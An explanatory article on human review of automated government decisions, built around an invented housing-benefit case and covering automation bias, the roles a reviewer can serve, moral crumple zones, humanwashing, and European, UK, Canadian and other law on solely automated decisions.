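# Human review of automated government decisions and whether it protects human dignity

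## What human review of automated government decisions is

Human review of automated government decisions is an official's examination of a software output about a particular person. Governments use software to grant and stop benefits, sort visa applications, assess taxes and select people for investigation, and many laws require a human to take some part in the result. This is commonly called having a "human in the loop". *Automating Misrecognition*, a study of disabled people's encounters with automated systems, explains that data scientists use the phrase broadly, for arrangements in which people and machines share the work and make up for each other's weaknesses. In government, the phrase has the narrower meaning that a person must act before a software output takes effect on someone, or may act afterwards.

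In an invented but ordinary case, a woman receives a housing benefit that depends on her income. Once a month the benefit agency's software compares her file with the tax authority's payroll records. In March the payroll records show wages of 1,400 euros that her file does not, so the software stops the benefit and prints a letter. The comparison cannot show whether she earned the money and failed to report it, or whether it is holiday pay that a former employer paid late, the wages of someone with the same name, or income she declared on a form that nobody has typed in yet.

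A person could step in at three points. The first is before the benefit stops, when an official could look at the mismatch, telephone the woman or the employer, and then decide whether to stop the benefit. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, treats this as potentially the most consequential moment for oversight, because the official can still prevent the harm. Checking every match takes staff time, even when the match is plainly right.

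Alternatively, the software could stop the benefit in clear cases and refer doubtful ones to an official. The EDPS gives nearly the same example, in which a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with declared income, or when someone has no papers to prove hardship. Referral saves work, but it depends on the software detecting which cases are doubtful, and the EDPS warns that systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits and may have no mechanism for handing a case over. The woman's case might never reach an official, because a wage figure from the tax authority looks like good evidence to a programmer.

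The last possibility is that the benefit stops and an official looks at the case only if the woman asks. This is the cheapest arrangement for the agency, but she has to open the letter, understand it, and find out where to write, while paying her rent without the benefit.

Agencies can test a system before launch or audit it later, but that work concerns the system as a whole. Here, a reviewer is the official who examines the system's output in an individual case, and the affected person is the person whose case it is.

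### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, with no human involvement that could change it. The March stop was an example. With decision support, the software gives an official a score, flag, summary or recommendation, and the official formally decides. Suppose the agency had sent the match to a caseworker's screen with the note "probable undeclared income", and the caseworker had pressed the stop button. The woman would have lost the same benefit for the same reason, but legally a human would have made the decision.

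How much the human reviewer adds is an open question in every such system. People tend to check a machine's output less than the case deserves, which psychologists call automation bias. The EDPS argues that if an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS's example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool. The EDPS does not say how often, and agreement alone would not prove deference, since officers may agree with a rating because it is right. This doubt does not undermine the EDPS's advice that, where staff rely heavily on recommendations, an agency should presume that the system operates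 on its own and organise oversight accordingly.

The difference between nominal and substantive review matters more than the formal distinction. Nominal review exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the outcome. Substantive review is done by someone who has the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different result, and who uses them. France's Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, made much the same distinction in a 2014 study. It recommended that the law confirm that human intervention must be real and not merely formal, and a deputy in the Assemblée nationale then put this proposal to the government. The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight a little differently, as involvement that improves the quality of decisions. That definition is hard to apply to a single case. If a reviewer examines the woman's file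 properly and finds that she did hide the wages, the review is substantive even though it has not improved the decision.

### What different software leaves to check

A reviewer's task depends on how the software produces its output. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic.

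In hand-coded systems, such as the housing benefit match, people write the rules, and no artificial intelligence is needed. The reviewer has to check whether the data are right, whether the rule states the law correctly and whether it fits the case. This is possible in principle, though thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for anyone to follow. A readable rule can also do harm that a reviewer cannot see in a single file. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment and so may exclude women on maternity leave. A reviewer who checks only whether the software applied the rule will miss this harm.

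Other systems learn their rules from past cases. A fraud model may score the woman by how closely her file resembles files in which investigators found fraud. A person can read how a glass-box model weighs each factor, but even an expert cannot readily do so with a black-box model. With either kind, the reviewer can check the inputs and look for independent evidence of fraud. The score is harder to check because it measures resemblance, and she may resemble people who committed fraud without having committed it herself.

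Language models are general-purpose systems that agencies can use to draft letters or summarise files. The reviewer has to compare the text with the original documents, because reading the summary alone will not reveal what it omits. Agentic systems carry out a series of steps, such as requesting a record and then updating a file. They leave a trail of actions to inspect, some of which may already have taken effect.

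These differences also limit what research on one system can show about another. In a sample of recent, highly cited papers on public administration, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% motivated their work with a different kind of system from the one they studied, and 41% drew conclusions more general than the system supported. An official who reads that reviewers "correct AI" or "defer to AI" can't tell where that finding applies without knowing which type of system the researchers studied.

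### Discretion at the front line

So far the woman's case has been about facts. Suppose the wages are real, but she earned them in two weeks of work she took on to pay for a funeral, and she declared them late because she was in hospital. The agency may take any of this into account only if its officials have discretion, which is the legal freedom to choose between outcomes in light of a person's circumstances.

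The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of this freedom in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which studies public employees who deal with citizens face to face, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. The public expects them both to apply the same rules to everyone and to respond to each person as an individual, and these demands conflict. If the caseworker overlooks the late declaration, another late claimant who met a stricter caseworker or told the story less well can fairly complain. But if caseworkers never make exceptions, the rules produce results that their makers might never have wanted. Front-line staff also have too many cases and too little time, so they rely on routines and shortcuts, which in effect become the policy that citizens experience.

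Rystrøm and colleagues take up Bovens and Zouridis's 2002 argument that hand-coded systems turn street-level bureaucracy, where officials make choices case by case, into "system-level" bureaucracy, where the choices are written into the code. Whoever wrote the housing benefit rule decided, perhaps without noticing, that hospital stays do not count. Someone who later reviews a decision may find that the system has no field for a hospital stay and that they have no power to take it into account.

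A system that combines a human and a machine does not automatically have the strengths of both, and can as easily join human slowness to a machine's inflexibility. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the idea that the machine should handle the rules and the person the circumstances. The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

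### Where the requirement came from

The legal requirement is older than most of the software it now applies to. In the 1970s the French government planned a database called SAFARI that would join its files on citizens through a single identifier. A news report exposed the plan, and the scandal led to a data protection law (Djeffal, 2020, *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*). According to Celeste and De Gregorio in *Digital Humanism*, the government's 1976 bill already contained a rule that no judicial or administrative decision assessing human behaviour could rest solely on automated processing.

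Parliament extended the rule to private bodies and made it stricter for courts. The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), became the act of 6 January 1978. Article 2 bars courts from basing such a decision on an automated profile of someone's personality, but lets administrative authorities and companies do so if the profile is not the *sole* basis. Article 3 gives people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results are used against them.

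The parliamentary report behind the act conceded that human decisions are fallible but warned of a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", and pointed to the "crime coefficients" then in use in the United States. In France, the danger was still mostly in the future. Other lawmakers were slow to adopt a similar rule. The original text of the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection, does not contain one. Celeste and De Gregorio find no other national law with such a rule before 1995, while Djeffal allows for "very few".

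The European Commission took up the French idea in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive, arguing that people lose the capacity to influence institutions that judge them by their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This early description of automation bias is an awkward argument for the rule that followed, because it concerns a person who defers to the computer, whereas Article 15 of the 1995 directive dealt with decisions "based solely on automated processing".

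Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to such decisions if they had legal or other significant effects and were based on an evaluation of personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. It might not have covered the woman's case, since comparing two wage figures hardly evaluates her conduct. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) considered the article one of the directive's most innovative provisions and one of the hardest to interpret. According to *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), some member states read it as a prohibition and others as a right to challenge a decision and ask for human involvement. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that it was little used in practice.

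The European Parliament's 2014 text for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covered profiling that led to decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and it required a human assessment with an explanation. "Predominantly" would have extended the rule to many systems that support human decisions. The 2016 compromise kept only "solely", and the rule, now Article 22, took effect in that form in May 2018. The same year, a modernised Convention 108 added a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision without having one's views considered.

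### Personhood in Europe, objectivity in the United States

Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, compares this European history with American law and finds two different ideas of what automation is. European lawmakers created a right to a human in order to protect the dignity of the person whose data the machine processes. Human dignity is each person's standing as someone whom others must treat as an end and answer to, not merely handle. On this view, the woman has a grievance even if the match was correct, because an institution took away her rent money without anyone considering her.

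According to Jones, American law promoted full automation as a way to establish fairness and objectivity. If the danger is an arbitrary or prejudiced official, a computer that applies one rule to everybody looks like a remedy, and putting the official back seems to restore the danger. The woman would then object that the match was wrong, or that the agency ran it on her and not on others. Such complaints, which Europeans also make, belong to administrative justice, the standards of lawful, fair and correctable decision-making that public bodies owe to individuals.

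Jones traces the difference to the cultures in which the laws arose, and there is European evidence for this. In 1983 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law and derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of personality and human dignity. Under the first article of the French act, computing must not harm "human identity". But there were other motives besides dignity. The concern in the French report was officials who hide behind computers, and the Commission's was the power of institutions over individuals. An American lawyer could share both concerns without any theory of personhood.

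The contrast has also weakened. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that American law is moving towards such a right, especially in criminal justice, and that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. Crootof and colleagues add that law already regularly affects whether people stay in the loop, often with bad results. In an earlier article, Jones doubted that lawmakers should focus on automation at all, because people and machines depend on each other and "humans will always be in the loop" somewhere. That human may be the caseworker who presses the button or the programmer who decided that hospital stays do not count.

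## Deciding what the reviewer is there to do

If the agency in the housing benefit case agrees that an official must look at every stop before it takes effect, it still has to decide what the official should achieve. The official could check whether the wages are real, write the woman a letter explaining the decision, telephone her to hear her side, or sign the stop so that somebody answers for it later. An official with two wage figures on a screen and three minutes per case can only sign. Crootof and colleagues observe that policymakers who want a human in the loop rarely say what the human is for. They argue that unless policymakers specify this, nobody can tell whether adding the human has worked.

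Their article lists nine possible roles, and one person may fill several at once. For three of them it also specifies what the person must have. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives genuine reasons needs insight into how the software reached its output, but no power to change it. Someone who is there to absorb blame may need only to be present. The same question has a rough answer for every role:

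| Role | What the reviewer needs | Evidence that the reviewer performed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors, rules that fit a case badly, and bias | Original records, time and the power to change the result; discretion for ill-fitting rules; figures on whole groups for bias | Reviewers change wrong outputs and leave right ones alone |
| Take over when the system fails | A way to stop the software, and the skill to do the work by hand | Drills, and records of how fast staff stopped a faulty run |
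| Give reasons | Insight into how the software reached its output | Reasons that match the real grounds and that the affected person can use in a challenge |
| Respect dignity | Contact with the affected person and time to listen | The person's account in the file, an answer to it, and what affected people report about their treatment |
| Bear responsibility | Power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision | A named official who could have decided otherwise |
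| Slow the system down | A step that the software cannot skip | A delay before the output takes effect, and some use of that delay |
| Signal that regulation has happened | Presence | An entry in a policy or on a form |
| Preserve jobs | A post | Staff numbers |
| Connect people with the software | Knowledge of the system and of the person's situation | Correct entries, and letters that people understand |

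### Correcting, explaining and listening

The most obvious reason to have a reviewer is to correct errors, and some reviewers do. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of AI in the British public sector, describes a social worker who had the AI assistant Copilot summarise an assessment. When she read the summary, she found it described something completely different. The participant said that the client might not have received the right care plan if she hadn't read it. Such stories are a biased sample, because reviewers can't report the errors they missed.

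Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and, if they did not reply, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no official involved. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The gap is weaker evidence for human review than it appears, because the cases that reached an official may have differed from the rest. An error rate of 44% is also a poor result for a process that accuses people of fraud.

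An agency can judge human review better by the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, than by the override rate, which is how often they overrule the software. The override rate rises just as much when reviewers change outputs that were right. To measure the detection rate, however, someone has to establish independently which outputs were wrong.

Bias is harder to correct than a wrong wage figure. *Interactive workshop* (2025), a report from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, describes a session in which participants worked through one health case and one welfare case. They concluded that reviewers were supposed to catch unfairness in systems that developers had built on the reviewers' own biased intuitions. This conclusion comes from expert discussion, not measurement, but the mechanism is plausible, because a fraud score trained on caseworkers' old suspicions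 will look sensible to those caseworkers.

Giving reasons has a different weakness, because a reviewer can give convincing reasons that are untrue. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people found legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. It mattered far more, though, whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated it. A human could therefore make a decision look more legitimate even if the explanation is poor, and a reviewer who does not know why the software flagged the woman can only invent a rationale afterwards. AlgoSoc treats giving reasons as a legal or performative role, not one that prevents harm. That seems too hasty, because if the letter tells the woman that a wage entry for March caused the stop, she can show that it was late holiday pay.

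The evidence needed to show that human review protects dignity depends on what the human is supposed to contribute. On one view that Crootof and colleagues describe, being judged by a human is itself a form of respect, so a record that a reviewer was on duty would be nearly enough. On the other view, the human protects dignity by doing something, such as considering the person's circumstances or letting her contest the decision. Testing this requires asking affected people whether anyone answered them, which researchers seldom do. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that work on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system, not on the affected person.

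Human review can also be useful because it is slow. Regulators could require human approval of individual share trades just to slow down high-frequency trading. In the benefit case, a week's delay gives the woman time to find her payslip, as long as the agency keeps paying her during that week. But the same delay would leave someone still waiting for a first payment without rent money for another week.

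Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop now serve only to signal that someone has done something about automation. Having a person click an approval button on every case doesn't prove that they do more than this, because the review may be nominal. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies the ways people take part in running systems, does not count someone as an overseer if they click "approve" each time without exercising judgement.

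### How the roles conflict

In a hypothetical case, software proposes stopping 100 people's benefits, and is right about 90 of them and wrong about 10. The agency tells its reviewers to telephone everyone and listen. The reviewers discover 6 of the 10 errors, but they also believe 9 people whose benefits should have stopped, and let them keep the money. The calls therefore raise the number of wrong outcomes from 10 to 13, so average accuracy falls even though everyone has had a hearing.

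Whether this is a failure depends on what the agency wanted. Wrongful stops have fallen from 10 to 4, and taking away someone's rent money by mistake may be worse than paying someone else for a month too long. But the agency cannot defend the calls as a way to raise accuracy. Crootof and colleagues make a similar argument about criminal sentencing. Even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than judges do, which they doubt, it might still be worth keeping a central role for the judge, who can give reasons and treat the defendant as a person.

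Responsibility for a decision can also discourage officials from correcting a tool's recommendation. According to the government's public register of algorithms, caseworkers have the final say when they use Avola, a tool that recommends whether someone is eligible for benefits. A participant in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions in which they decide. The participant suggested, without having observed it, that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff whenever they depart from the recommendation. If only disagreement requires a report, a tired official has a good reason to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing agreements as well as disagreements, and making sure that overriding a recommendation does not harm the careers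 of staff who are measured by how many cases they close.

The stated reason for having a reviewer sometimes hides another, such as protecting jobs. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have an interest in arguing that only they can catch the machine's mistakes. They may be right, in which case keeping them both corrects errors and protects jobs. But the argument draws attention away from improving the software, which might correct more errors with fewer staff. Crootof and colleagues would prefer people to defend the jobs openly.

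### What the policies ask for

Laws and guidance mostly do not specify what role the reviewer should play. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance papers, court rulings and manuals and sorts them by the principle each one stresses.

Twenty of the policies, all proposed or enacted laws, restrict decisions made *solely* by automated means. Most follow the GDPR, and twelve give people a right to human intervention after the decision. Such rules require a human but don't specify what that person should do. Green argues that, read literally, these laws make even nominal human involvement enough to avoid the restriction, and that they don't cover much of the software that helps people make decisions.

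Another fourteen documents stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal decision is likely to have a high impact. However, ten of the fourteen concern American tools that score defendants or families for risk, and Green sought these out because the tools were controversial, so the count is a poor guide to how common this approach is worldwide.

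The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human input. A Washington State law on facial recognition uses the word, as do the UK's data protection regulator and an expert group that advised the European Commission. None of the seven defines it precisely, but Green finds three components in them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on its output. Someone who meets these conditions is equipped to correct errors, but could still never speak to the affected person or give her a reason for the decision.

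The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis* shows the trouble an unclear role can cause. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and that there is no reason to show judges the score if they must reach the result they would have reached anyway. One could read the ruling more charitably, as a finding that the score did not harm Loomis. But it still gives later judges little guidance on whether to correct the score, learn from it or ignore it.

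Green then argues from experiments that people cannot reliably do what any of the three kinds of policy requires. Green wants institutions to justify an algorithm before anyone uses it.

### Taking the blame

Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to decide what help job seekers get. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to its limits, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff would review. Green argues that describing an algorithm in both ways lets an agency take credit for it when things go well and blame the staff when they don't.

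*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares staff in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The accident began with clogged filters, a problem managers had ignored. A valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. Misleading information in the control room led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "human error" on its front page. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but blaming only them leaves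 out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was held to account. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only about two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the cause. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident. This limits how far the idea applies to government, because wrong benefit decisions are often discovered slowly and one at a time.

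A wrongful arrest in Detroit is closer to Elish's cases. Police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green grants that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) expects that a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice will likewise take the blame for its errors.

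Crootof and colleagues suggest that it might be fair to hold a reviewer responsible if the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An agency that provides less than this has appointed someone to take the blame, even if the job description says otherwise.

### Humanwashing

Companies greenwash when they make a product sound less harmful to the environment than it is. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people now use "human in the loop" in much the same way, to make decision systems sound safe without disclosing what the human does.

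They object in part to the word "loop". Early work on remotely controlled robots involved a real loop, in which sensors sent information to a controller and the controller sent instructions back to the machine. A person could sit in that loop and steer. A benefit system takes in records from many places and produces a decision, with no such return path. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" means being kept informed, usually without being expected to act. An agency can therefore use the phrase to suggest that an official controls a decision when the official only hears about it.

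Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether the human takes part in training the system or in its decisions. If it is decisions, they advise asking what effect the human is supposed to have and whether there is any evidence of it. If there is no evident effect, the human's presence is probably humanwashing. Their paper is an argument about language and does not measure how common humanwashing is. The test needs care because a reviewer who clearly explains a correct decision affects the person concerned without changing the outcome, and an auditor who looked only for changed decisions would dismiss that work as having no effect.

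### Naming the role first

The reviewer's role should be stated before the review is designed. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state it, or at least to require whoever builds or runs the system to do so. Regulators could apply lighter scrutiny to those who justify the role well, and fine those who refuse to state it or describe it inaccurately.

In the housing benefit case, the agency might set up a telephone line so that anyone whose benefit is about to stop can speak to an official. Suppose callers say that the official listened and explained the wage mismatch clearly, but the official cannot open the payroll records or cancel a stop. The line is working if its purpose is to give reasons, but if its purpose is to correct errors, it has failed, and the agency needs to give the official access to the records and the power to cancel a stop. An agency that never wrote down the purpose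 could cite the satisfied callers as proof that its decisions are safe.

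## Finding out whether the law requires a human and what counts as one

Administrative procedure acts, data protection law, court rulings, AI legislation and budget-office memos contain rules on when a human must take part in a government decision. Some rules depend on how the software works, some on how serious the decision is, and some on whether a person had a real part in it. An agency that wants to use software to stop housing benefits has to find out whether software may make this decision alone, whether the law treats its current process as software deciding alone, and what powers the official then has and what rights the affected person has.

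### Whether software may make the decision alone

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely automatically only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, which is the latitude officials sometimes have in applying a vague legal term. For example, software may calculate a fee from a published scale, but it may not decide whether a late declaration deserves leniency.

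The section covers only acts that software issues entirely, so an authority that has an official make the final decision does not need to meet these conditions. German housing benefit falls under the Social Code instead, and section 31a of that code's tenth book is looser. It allows full automation as long as nothing in the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it, and it does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. Under both laws, an authority that automates must still consider significant facts that the person supplies and the automatic procedure would have missed. If the woman whose benefit stopped in March writes that she was in hospital, in practice an official has to read her letter.

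French law limits fully automated decisions mainly by requiring authorities to explain them. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the Constitutional Council upheld a law that let authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone, because the law included safeguards. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm, must not process sensitive data such as health records, and must be able to explain in detail and intelligibly how it applied the algorithm to that person. If a legally protected secret prevents the authority from disclosing how the algorithm works, the algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a decision. The Council concluded from the duty to explain that an authority also may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

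This rule still allows some machine learning. An authority could train a fraud model on past cases, freeze it so that it no longer revises its own rules, then test and approve it. The authority would still have to explain each result in detail, which is difficult with a black-box model, so the duty to explain may exclude more systems than the rule on self-revision does. French law also bars an authority from deciding an administrative appeal by automated processing alone.

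Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, took a stricter view in judgment 8472 of December 2019. The education ministry had used software to assign teachers to posts around the country, and teachers sent far from home challenged the results. The court held that an algorithm may not be the only basis for a decision that significantly affects someone. A person must contribute to the decision and be able to check, confirm or refute the automatic result, which the court called, in English, "human in the loop". Unlike section 35a, the judgment allows software in discretionary decisions as well as in those where the law dictates the answer.

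Italy's Law 132 of 2025 put a similar idea into statute. Public administrations may use AI to support their decisions, but a person keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for the result. Neither the judgment nor the statute specifies how closely that person must look at each case, and an official who can refute the software may rarely do so.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as amended in June 2025, grades federal decisions by their likely effects. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four levels. Effects at level I are small, brief and reversible, while those at level IV are severe and irreversible. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

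A department might rate the effect of wrongly stopping a benefit as reversible because it expects to repay the money within days, but a tenant who lost her home in the meantime would disagree. The department that wants the software also fills in the questionnaire, so it has an interest in a low score. But it must publish the assessment, so an auditor can compare its answers with what happened to people.

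New Zealand's Privacy Act contains no general right of this kind, and a 2026 bill there deals specifically with automating benefit decisions. If a statute covers a particular benefit, an adviser should read it before the general law, because general rules on automation often exempt decisions that another law authorises, as the GDPR does.

### When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's housing benefit clearly meets that threshold. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A benefit agency will normally need an authorising law, because it has no contract with the claimant and she can hardly consent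 freely when her rent depends on agreeing.

Her right to human intervention also depends on which exception applies. Paragraph 3 of the article guarantees human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision, but only for decisions that rest on contract or consent. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must lay down suitable safeguards. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, includes human intervention among them, but a recital does not create a right by itself. An official therefore has to check the national statute as well to find out whether a claimant may ask for a person.

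Most arguments about Article 22 are about what "solely" means. The EU's data protection regulators, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

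The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. A review by an official who has three minutes, two wage figures and no power to reverse a decision to stop benefits would fail the same test.

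#### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the EU extended Article 22 in another way in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

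The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, since the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would say it had made no decision. The Court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must comply with it even if the affected person never invokes the right.

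Suppose a private company scores benefit claimants for fraud risk, and an official stops the benefits of nearly everyone who scores above 80. Under the Court's reasoning, the company has already made an automated decision by producing the score, and the official's involvement does not change that. The arrangement therefore needs a law that authorises it and protects the claimants.

It is less certain whether the judgment applies when the agency calculates the score itself. The case involved two organisations, and an agency cannot claim to lack access to its own software, so the gap in protection that concerned the Court is smaller. But the Court also defined "decision" broadly to stop organisations from circumventing the article, and an agency could also circumvent it by passing a score from one department to another. A cautious agency will assume that the judgment applies here too.

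The Court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly". Frequent agreement does not by itself prove deference, so an agency that wants to show that its officials really decide needs records of what they looked at and how they reached their conclusions.

#### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, which puts a version of the regulators' test into the statute. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

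UK data protection law no longer generally restricts significant automated decisions. Article 22B restricts them mainly where they use sensitive data, such as information about health. For other decisions, an authority may generally use software alone if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The authority also still needs a legal power to make the decision.

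These rules could have a perverse effect in the housing benefit case. The March stop used only wage figures, so Article 22B would not prevent it. A system that also considered the woman's hospital stay would be using health data and would face the stricter rule. The agency therefore has a reason to exclude from its automated process the fact that might excuse her late declaration.

### How a little human involvement removes the safeguards

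Samiul Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards in Article 22C do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. Article 22 of the GDPR has the same limit, except in cases covered by the SCHUFA judgment. Safeguards limited to "solely" automated decisions share this gap, because they no longer apply once an agency adds just enough human involvement.

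Suppose two UK agencies buy the same fraud model. At the first, the software stops benefits by itself, so Article 22C requires the agency to tell people about the decision, let them give their side and let them ask for a human to review it. At the second, an official spends ten minutes on each case, opens the payroll records and occasionally rejects the score. This involvement is probably meaningful, in which case Article 22C does not apply, even though the score still determines most outcomes. Human attention before the decision may well be worth more to claimants than a right to ask for it afterwards, but the second agency's claimants have none of the rights in Article 22C.

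Data protection law still lets claimants ask for their data and correct mistakes in it, and benefit law may let them appeal. *Samiul Huq* argues that the common-law duty to inquire also applies to officials who use AI recommendations. But a claimant who does not know that a score influenced the decision is unlikely to ask how reliable that score was.

The rules on "solely" automated decisions still apply to an agency whose officials approve every score without looking, because their involvement is not meaningful. But this is hard for a claimant to prove. The letter she receives may carry an official's name and look like any other, and the agency holds the records of how long the official spent on her case. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. This helped the Uber drivers once they were in court, but it does little for a claimant who has no reason to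 suspect that the review was nominal.

There is a case for some threshold, because almost every official uses software and it would make little sense to apply special safeguards whenever someone looked up an address. But the threshold need not depend on whether a human took part. The "predominantly" wording that the European Parliament proposed in 2014 did not depend on this. Canada's directive covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer. In France, the duty to tell people about an algorithm applies even when the algorithm was only part of the basis for the decision.

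### What the reviewer must be able to do and what the person can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers decision support. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. It requires that people be able to oversee these systems, but not that an official make each decision.

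Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, which develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design it so that the people overseeing it can do the following:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
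- interrupt it, for example with a stop button

For systems that identify people remotely by biometric data, such as their faces, the article also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement seems to suit cases like the false facial recognition match in Detroit, but EU or national lawmakers can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

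Article 26 applies to the deployer, which here is the benefit agency. The agency must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 27, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses such a system, and the assessment must describe its oversight measures. An auditor can ask for that assessment and compare it with what reviewers do.

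None of this specifies how much time a reviewer should have. "Necessary support" could include enough time to read the file, but an agency might claim to comply because its official has completed the training and has an override button. The official would then have the formal power to reach a different result, but might not have time to read each file if 400 were due by the evening.

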